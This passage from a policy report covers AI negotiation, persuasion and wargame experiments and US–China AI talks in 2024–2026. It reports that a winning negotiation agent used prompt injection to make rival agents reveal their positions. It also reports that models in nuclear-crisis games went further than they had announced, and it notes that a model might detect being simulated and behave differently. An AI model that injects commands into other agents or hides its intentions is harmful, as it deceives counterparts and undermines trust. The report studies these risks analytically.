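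Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals. When dominant agents reached a deal, they got more for themselves but created less value for the two sides together. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, since a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating however badly the other side treats it.

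The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages so that the models receiving them would follow them. This made other agents reveal their negotiating positions. Its opponents afterwards gave it some of the lowest satisfaction ratings in the competition. But another agent, told to plan step by step before making offers, claimed more value than about 93% of the agents and still got higher satisfaction ratings than about 97% of them. A satisfied opponent may therefore have given away a lot. All of these ratings came from AI agents, so they are only weak evidence of how people would react.

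These results suggest that the side with the weaker AI could sometimes outbargain the stronger side by writing better instructions or by attacking the stronger side's AI agent. The creator of the prompt-injection agent worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems to large corporations, so such methods may already be in commercial use.

### Persuading people

A government's delegate would also have to persuade the people who approve a deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after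 chatting with a person or an AI. The table gives the change relative to a chat about something else:

| Persuader | Increase in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

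The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages sent at human typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

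Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. AI persuasion might therefore sway a treaty vote held soon after a campaign, but do much less to sustain support for the treaty over the years.

### From used bicycles to treaties

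Negotiating a pause in AI development is very different from selling a bicycle. A sale usually requires agreement on only a price and ends when the goods change hands, whereas a pause agreement has many clauses that both sides must follow for months or years. Two countries that fail to agree may also go on racing, while a buyer and seller lose little if a sale falls through.

Governments are also harder to outwit than the participants in these experiments. They have specialist staff, intelligence services and time to check claims, and can run a proposed text through several models. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the study's participants. A gap between models would therefore probably affect the main terms of a treaty less than the price of a used bicycle. It could matter more in the details, where one badly drafted exception might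 allow a rival to keep developing a dangerous system.

*TradeWar* (2026) is closer to diplomacy because its models negotiate over trade. But it describes its setting as stylised and its results as unsuitable for predicting real negotiations or recommending policy. None of these experiments measures how much a better model would gain in talks between governments.

### A worse bargain can still be worth taking

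Suppose two rivals would gain 10 in total by agreeing to pause instead of racing. If their negotiating tools are equally good, they might get 5 each. If one side's better AI gives it a bargaining weight of 0.7, the split is 7 to 3. The weaker side still gains 3, so unequal tools alone need not stop a deal. The weaker side only needs an AI good enough to tell whether an offer is better than no deal.

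A side that cannot tell whether the other side's AI will talk it into a bad deal may refuse to negotiate. Suppose the bad deal would leave it worse off by 10 and a fair agreement would be worth 5 to it. It would then accept up to a one-in-three chance of the bad deal. If a fair agreement were worth only 3, it would walk away if the chance were above 3/13, or about 23%.

Rivals may also dislike seeing each other gain. If every unit that goes to the stronger side reduces the weaker side's satisfaction by half a unit, a split of 7 to 3 is worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 to the weaker side, so it refuses. It would still accept 5 to 5, which is worth 2.5. States have a practical reason to think this way if the stronger side could use its extra gains to build up its forces or its AI.

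### When a deal would shift power

The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why a state that expects to grow weaker may fight. Its rival can promise to treat it generously later, but will have no reason to keep that promise once power has shifted. The same reasoning applies to the AI capability race.

Suppose two states have 10 to divide in each of two periods. If the weakening state races now, it has a 70% chance of winning everything in both periods, and racing reduces its payoff by 1. Its expected payoff is 0.7 × 20 − 1 = 13. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole 10 in the first period. By the second period, its chance of winning has fallen to 20%, so racing would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and its rival doesn't need to offer more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 11, so the weakening state races.

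The race is wasteful for both states. The rival expects 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 from it. If the weakening state could count on 10 today and 3.5 tomorrow, it would get 13.5 and its rival 6.5. But the rival could cut the 3.5 to 1 tomorrow.

In this example, the weakening state races if its chance of winning today is more than

(1 + its chance tomorrow) / 2.

If the chance tomorrow is 20%, the cutoff is 60%. The cost of racing does not appear in the formula because that cost lowers both the value of racing today and the rival's minimum offer tomorrow by the same amount.

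Expecting a disadvantage in future negotiations can lead a weakening state to race now. Suppose its chance of winning a race tomorrow is 30% instead of 20%. Racing tomorrow would be worth 2 to it and 6 to its rival, so a deal that avoids the race saves 2. With equally good tools, the weakening state would get half of that saving, and waiting would be worth 10 + 2 + 1 = 13, the same as racing now. If it expects its rival's better AI to leave it only 30% of the saving, waiting is worth 12.6, and it races today.

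A country could face this choice if it had a lead in AI but expected its rival to have more computing power by the end of a pause. Limits on both countries' computing power would help by slowing the shift. In the first example, the weakening state would be as willing to wait as to race if its chance of winning fell only to 40%.

A large enough concession made in advance would also work. In the first example, the rival could add something worth between 2 and 4 to its offer of 10 today, and both sides would do better than in a race. An AI mediator that searched across trade, technology and other issues might find such a concession. It has to be something the rival cannot take back later, as it could a promise about the future.

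### Negotiating skill as part of the prize

If the most capable AI is also the best negotiator, the winner of the race can expect better terms in later deals, which makes winning more attractive. In the earlier example from Abraham and colleagues' model, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. If first place is worth 10 more than second, this brings an expected gain of 2, before subtracting the losses from accelerating.

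Now suppose the two countries will later negotiate over another 10, and the winner of the race will use its better AI to get 7 instead of 5. The difference between first and second place grows by 4, and the gain from accelerating alone rises to 2.8. If acceleration lowers each country's payoff by 2.5, this turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

A leader that expects its negotiating AI to improve faster than its rival's may also delay talks. If it would get half of a surplus of 10 today but 70% in a year, it gains by waiting as long as the surplus is still above about 7.1 by then. For the same reason, the laggard should want to settle early.

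These effects may be small when rivals are only a few months apart. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, sellers got 14% less with GPT-3.5 than with DeepSeek-R1, but only 7% less with the larger Qwen model. Two developers at the frontier could be much more evenly matched. The effects would also shrink if the laggard could buy or copy a good enough negotiating system.

### Giving both sides good tools

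The simplest remedy is to let both sides use the same model. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. But two sides with the same model can still differ in skill, as the MIT competition showed, and the weaker side may also have less computing power or worse information about its rival.

The supplier also has a lot of influence, even when both sides have equal access to its models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could affect the outcome by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A Chinese delegation using an American model would have to worry about this, and about whether the supplier could read its instructions.

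An open model, which anyone can download, would reduce the second worry because each side could run it on its own machines. DeepSeek-R1, which was among the best at selling in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, is an open model. The first worry would remain if the developer had trained a hidden bias into the model. A developer could also release one model and keep a better one for itself. If it released its best model, it would give rivals the capability they are racing to develop. Releasing a slightly older model might be a reasonable compromise if that model was good enough to check a deal.

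A shared mediator could limit the advantage of a better delegate by proposing an equal split of the estimated gains. Each side's delegate would still try to influence the estimate, and a side that expected to win 70% of the gains in direct talks might refuse the mediator. The side that ends up with the weaker AI has the best chance of getting a mediator if both sides agree to one before either knows who will have the better AI.

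Slower talks might also help. AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write short messages at human speed, so negotiators could agree to limit the length and pace of exchanges. This would give each side time to check the other's claims, but the talks would lose some of the speed that makes AI negotiation attractive. Each side could also use ordinary software to block any deal outside its delegate's authority, instead of relying on the delegate to stay within it.

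### Promises that a rival can read

AI delegates might be able to show each other exactly how they will decide, which human negotiators cannot do. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, in which mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each 2, and racing against a restrained rival gives 4 to one and 1 to the other. One side submits a program that restrains itself if the other program is an exact copy, and races otherwise. The payoffs are then:

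| | Rival submits the copy rule | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy rule** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Always race** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If the rival uses the copy rule, the best reply is to use it too. This makes restraint an equilibrium even in a game played only once with no outside penalty. Adopting the rule also never does worse than always racing. Both sides racing is still an equilibrium, but neither side has to trust the other to leave it.

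The rule is fragile, since a single extra space in one program would make the two sides race. Later researchers proposed programs that respond to what the other program does rather than to its exact text. One such program restrains itself with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the rival's program and copies its choice. Two such programs always end up restraining themselves. Each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but the 5% chance of stopping at each step ends this after about 20 steps on average. Against a program that always races, the expected payoff falls only from 2 to 1.95.

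Applying this to governments is much harder. A program can guarantee restraint only if it controls what a country does, and a government could ignore the program or use data centres hidden from it. Chips that enforced agreed rules would come closer to guaranteeing restraint. A rival could also inspect every number inside a large AI model and still be unable to predict its decisions. Simulating the model would give misleading results if it detected the simulation and behaved differently.

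Openness also creates a problem for bargaining, because a rival that can simulate a delegate can test thousands of offers to find the worst one the delegate will accept. The delegate would therefore need a small public program that carries out its commitments, separate from the private system that stores the limits on what it will concede.

### The race to commit first

The power to make binding promises also includes the power to make binding threats. Suppose two rivals could gain 10 by pausing and must agree how to divide it. Each can give way or hold firm:

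| | Rival gives way | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Hold firm** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If one side irrevocably commits to holding firm and its rival sees this in time, the rival does better to give way and get 2 than to hold firm and get nothing. The side that commits first therefore gets 8 instead of the 5 it would get from an even split. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they reach no deal and race. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each holds firm with probability 0.6. They fail to agree 36% of the time, and each expects 3.2, less than from an even split.

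Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the AI Futures Project, described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He worries that parties will rush to commit before thinking through the consequences. A careful side that spends a week studying the problem may find that a reckless one has already committed. Not knowing what the rival has done can even be an advantage, because a side that learns of a commitment has a reason to give in to it. Better AI could make this worse by letting one side commit within seconds and prove that it cannot back out. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe the same problem when they warn of a race to extort others.

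One reply is that a sensible party would adopt a policy of never giving in to such demands. A rival that knows this gets nothing by committing to hold firm, so it does better to settle for 5. But the policy has to be in place before the rival commits, so the two sides still race to commit first. They may also disagree about what counts as extortion. If the leader thinks it deserves 6 as compensation for its lead, and the follower refuses to take less than 5, their claims add up to 11 and there is no deal.

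A party can reduce the damage from such disagreements by sometimes accepting unfair demands, but rarely enough that a rival gains nothing on average by making them. If a rival demands 8 instead of 5, for example, the party can accept up to 62.5% of the time. A demand for 6 is less unfair, so the party can accept it up to 83% of the time. Honest disagreements about fairness would then usually still end in a deal.

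Programs that can read each other could also support an even split, if each accepts half when the other does and holds firm otherwise. However, Tennenholtz showed that readable programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself, which here includes a split of 8 to 2 as well as 5 to 5. The programs make a deal enforceable but don't determine which deal the parties choose, so the parties can still race to set the terms.

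Governments cannot yet commit this firmly, since leaders can change their minds and their successors can reverse a policy. This limits the danger for now, but it also prevents governments from making fully binding promises of restraint.

Banning threats while keeping useful commitments would be difficult, because many of the pauses discussed above rely on a threat to restart the race if the other side cheats, which looks much like a threat to race unless the other side makes concessions. A shared system could distinguish the two by enforcing only penalties that both sides had accepted in advance, for breaches that both had defined. But a side with better AI could still build its own commitment system and use it before the talks began.

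## How language models play arms-race games

A government that asks an AI system whether to accept a pause, or has one negotiate on its behalf, relies on the system's leanings as well as its skill. If the system favours racing, it could prevent a deal that both sides would prefer. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether language models would show restraint when put in charge of simulated AI companies, ministries and nuclear-armed states.

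### A race in which risk builds up

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the race game that people had played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players each run an AI company. In every round, they choose simultaneously between safe development, which advances their company one step, and unsafe development, which advances it one and a half steps and earns more that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level.

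Only a winner faces the danger. It loses everything with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum is 60% and it was unsafe in half the rounds, for example, the probability is 30%. From these rules, we can work out what a company earns on average if it makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
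|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the lowest risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. At the two higher risks, a choice between always safe and always unsafe is a trust dilemma, in which staying safe is best only if the rival does too. But a company can also cheat just once. In a nine-round race between two safe companies, one unsafe round breaks the tie and carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, even when the maximum risk is 90%. If the rival never responds, cheating once raises the company's payoff from 59 to about 99.

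Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. GPT-5 nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4 nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report how the choices over the whole race changed with risk:

| Model | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
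| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as risk rose, while the two small OpenAI models barely reacted. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, acting unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. That pattern gives the best result in the first table when both players follow the same policy. People were no more careful at 90% risk than at 60%.

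The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but it had almost no predictive value for GPT-5 nano. This matters for a pause that depends on each side responding to what the other does, because a delegate that ignores the rival's last move can neither reward restraint nor punish a breach, even if it is careful itself.

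An average can also hide how similar a model's games are. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games fell into all eleven, but nearly all the games of the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both of which began with mutual safety. A rival that had studied such a model could predict its moves much better than a person's.

Adding companies to the race had no consistent effect on how often models were unsafe. Pham and colleagues tested this only with the two small OpenAI models, in ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs also changed with the number of companies. If every company is safe in a round, each gains 0.33 when there are three companies and loses 0.2 when there are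 five. The results therefore can't show whether a crowded race makes models less careful, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues told some models how much appetite for risk the executive they were playing had, on a six-step scale. Moving from the lowest step to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's risk preferences, measured before the game, had almost no relationship with how they played. So a government might change its AI adviser's advice more by telling it to be bold than by switching to another company's model.

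### Arms control as a one-off choice

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on single decisions in 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. Most of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts (the trust dilemma) or games of chicken. In chicken, each side does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both get their worst outcome if neither gives way. The same model usually decided for both sides, and the researchers counted how often the two decisions produced the best combined result.

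Overall, that happened 61% of the time. Of these three games, the models did best in chicken (77%) and worse in the stag hunt (57%) and the prisoner's dilemma (47%). The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
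| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

Gemini 3 Flash usually reached the best result in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but rarely in the prisoner's dilemma, where it is not. The stag hunt results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are more worrying for a pause agreement, because if the AI race is a trust dilemma like the stag hunt, these models would often fail to reach the outcome both sides rank first.

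In one scenario, which is close to the subject of a real arms-control negotiation, the defence minister of a mid-sized state must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while the main rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Cobben and colleagues score Claude's answer higher because it is better for the two states together, but the scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, so a minister advised by Claude would lose out to one advised by Grok. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were six points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Governments that noticed this might start to prefer less cooperative advisers.

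How a game was presented also affected the models' answers. Adding numerical payoffs to the story in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken reduced the share of socially best outcomes by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas, leaving only the numbers, the models chose mutual defection, the equilibrium, about 91% of the time. An analyst who reduces a treaty to a payoff table before consulting a model may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes what is at stake.

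### Mediators and contracts that exist only in the prompt

Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models. They added text to each scenario stating, for example, that the sides could exchange messages, sign a contract or receive private recommendations from a trusted mediator. Without any remedy, these models reached the best total result 62% of the time. The mediator raised that share by 31 percentage points, and contracts raised it by only 3.

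In chicken, the share of games in which both sides stood firm, the worst outcome, rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models often stood firm when told that their rival would give way, and because this happened on both sides, neither gave way. The models could read about an agreement and then ignore it, whereas a real contract would have bound both sides.

The mediator's success is encouraging for the AI mediators that Forethought proposes, but it probably overstates what they could do. The prompt describes the mediator as trustworthy, even though trustworthiness is the hardest thing for rival states to establish. And in a prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates on a mediator's advice acts against its own side's interests, because a recommendation cannot change the payoffs. Language models may do this because developers train them to follow instructions, a habit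 governments don't have.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer confrontations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed its rival, forecast the rival's next move, announced its own intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

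In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those aimed at military targets in the disputed area. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as raising an alert, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Eight forms of concession were available, but no model chose any of them, even when losing.

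Gemini did what it had announced about half the time, and the other two models did so nearly three-quarters of the time. Claude kept to its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but went further than announced in 60% to 70% of cases at the middle and high levels. Payne interprets this as building trust to exploit it later.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a crisis had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually without using nuclear weapons, but won six of its eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in all of them. With so few games, a gap in wins this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change. But if the effect is real, it matters for pause talks, where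 a negotiator may believe that a rival is months away from a decisive lead. A model that seemed restrained in untimed tests could give very different advice under that pressure.

In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and on the 19th Gemini forecast that it would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign instead. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2 had announced the same campaign it launched. According to the detailed rules, a rival learned of an announcement only on the next turn, together with the action. Misleading announcements could therefore damage or build a reputation, but they could not mislead a rival about the move it was facing. This makes them weaker evidence of deception than a lie told during a negotiation.

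### Criticism of the nuclear games

The rules rewarded escalation by shifting territory towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also told the models that one leader was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again. Gemini was therefore partly repeating its briefing when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would be under rules that rewarded compromise.

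*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, criticises another rule. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, but never with a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both were attributed to GPT-5.2, which had chosen less extreme actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The post also points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves across both sides, so a few strikes were enough to produce the 95% figure that made headlines. Payne described the models to Axios as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

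Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object more broadly that wargames exist to study human judgement. They argue that we learn about models from games between models, but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They also suggest that the models escalate because of their training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would also apply to arms races.

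Training on human feedback may make models less likely to escalate. Payne suspects it explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline. In an earlier wargame described by Stanford HAI, all five models escalated, and the most escalatory was the only one without such training. Five models are too few to separate the effect of training from other differences between the models.

Researchers have since studied different questions instead of repeating Payne's games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests how models respond when a prompt calls a threat existential or mentions the size of the available weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English and examines whether using another language could make models more restrained. Such an effect would matter in talks between the United States and China if each side consulted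 the same model in its own language.

### People in a similar role-play

Human players also race in such games. In Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise about the future of AI, participants act for states and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from facilitators who had overseen 43 games over four years. In these games, races were destabilising and cybersecurity was often critical, but players also reached international agreements, which then came under strain.

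Payne's games and Intelligence Rising had different rules, so comparing them doesn't show that models are less willing than people to make deals. Payne's games could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or at the turn limit, but not in a treaty. In the bargaining experiments, where the task was to agree on a price, models did make concessions. The lessons from Intelligence Rising are also the impressions of the people who ran it, without a controlled comparison, and its players were not risking their own countries. A fairer test would give models the same role-play, including the chance to negotiate an agreement and a later incentive to break it.

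### From player to adviser

Gemini 3 Flash took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, and its behavior in one game was a poor guide to its behavior in another. A government therefore could not safely choose an adviser based on one such test. The model was among the most cooperative in the stag hunt and in chicken, but it rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the race, it was always unsafe when the risk was lowest and unsafe about half the time when the risk was highest. Although a nuclear crisis has much in common with chicken, Gemini 3 Flash was also the only model that deliberately started an all-out nuclear war.

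The models may also look reckless or cautious because they have lost track of the state of the race. Pham and colleagues tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, and larger models would probably do better.

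Test results also go out of date quickly. Providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests, so nobody can now check whether Grok would reliably choose to accelerate. Some tendencies may carry over from one model to the next, since Payne thinks his results resemble those of an earlier generation of models from the same companies. But a government would still have to test the version it meant to use and retest it after each update.

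In all three experiments, the model's choice took effect without a person's approval. A minister could reject a reckless recommendation, and Panda and Reddie think models could help human players by suggesting how an adversary might respond. But a model could influence a minister's decision through such forecasts alone. In the trust dilemma at the start of the report, restraint is worthwhile if the rival is at least 50% likely to show it too, so lowering the minister's estimate from 55% to 45% would make racing look like the better choice. Payne's models made their worst forecasts when a deadline changed a rival's behaviour, which is also when a minister would have the least time to check them.

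A government could test for some of this before any talks. It could give the model the same draft agreement from the government's own side and from the rival's, with and without a deadline, and with cautious and bold instructions. If the recommendation changed when only the instructions did, officials would know that the advice reflected the attitude in their own instructions.

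## US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI, on and off, since 2023. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed to slow AI development. Their talks give some idea of which obstacles between real rivals an AI negotiation tool could remove.

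### Geneva and Peru

The two governments first held high-level talks on AI in California in 2023. President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious then about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 to follow up. Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US controls on chip exports.

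MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, put some of the blame on the makeup of the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. But a government that thinks a meeting is really about chips has little reason to send engineers. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

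In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, and would not stop either country from using AI in the early-warning systems that inform it. Press reports nonetheless often describe the statement as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each apparently preferred restraint whatever its rival did, so the statement needed no monitoring or penalties.

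### Mythos revives the talks

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but the administration showed little interest until April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and said it would not release the model to the public. The announcement alarmed officials in both capitals, so they explored reviving the talks before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

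After that summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Mythos also showed how little the two sides were ready to share. Anthropic gave organisations in 15 countries access to help them fix their systems, but included no Chinese organisations, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, then lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. A Chinese delegation that relied on an American model in negotiations would have to worry about suddenly losing access to it.

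### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The AI discussion took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

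Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a regular dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents, but did not define "incident" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

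Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

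Six days later, the United States introduced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met warmly in Shenzhen on 19 November. But they had so far agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of incidents, and its scope remained unclear (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

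Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government explained how anyone would monitor it. On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but again gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

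The next formal exchange was due on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. It is unclear whether the exchange took place or what it achieved.

### What the talks should be for

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants the dialogue to lead to agreements that limit AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying these would probably place "some constraints" on China and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also favours tighter chip controls to preserve the American lead. Chinese officials who already suspected a trap would see this combination as strong evidence of one.

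MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides should use the dialogue to share information rather than negotiate. Experts from each side would explain how they test for a few technical dangers, such as hacking, help with building weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each government would then decide by itself what precautions to take. Export controls and China's support for open models would stay off the agenda. The two sides might agree on red lines later, once they trust each other more.

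This approach would be enough for precautions that each country wants to take anyway. In a trust dilemma, it could also give each side some evidence that the other takes the danger seriously, but it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma.

The Chinese proposals are in some ways more ambitious. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, set out three possible subjects for November in *What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?*. The first was a shared classification of AI risks, because the two sides can't coordinate if they disagree about which risks are major. The second was rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, with consequences for failing to report them. The third was a larger role for other countries. In the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what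 developers must do before releasing a system.

McGuire told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the US–China relationship could support for now, according to VOA. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

These disagreements affect which tools would be useful. If the two sides only exchange information, they need good translation and a way to compare their tests. A mediator becomes useful when they start to bargain, and an auditor becomes useful when one side's restraint depends on the other's.

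### Talking while racing

One could object that the talks give both governments cover to keep racing. Trump said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share technology while the country was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

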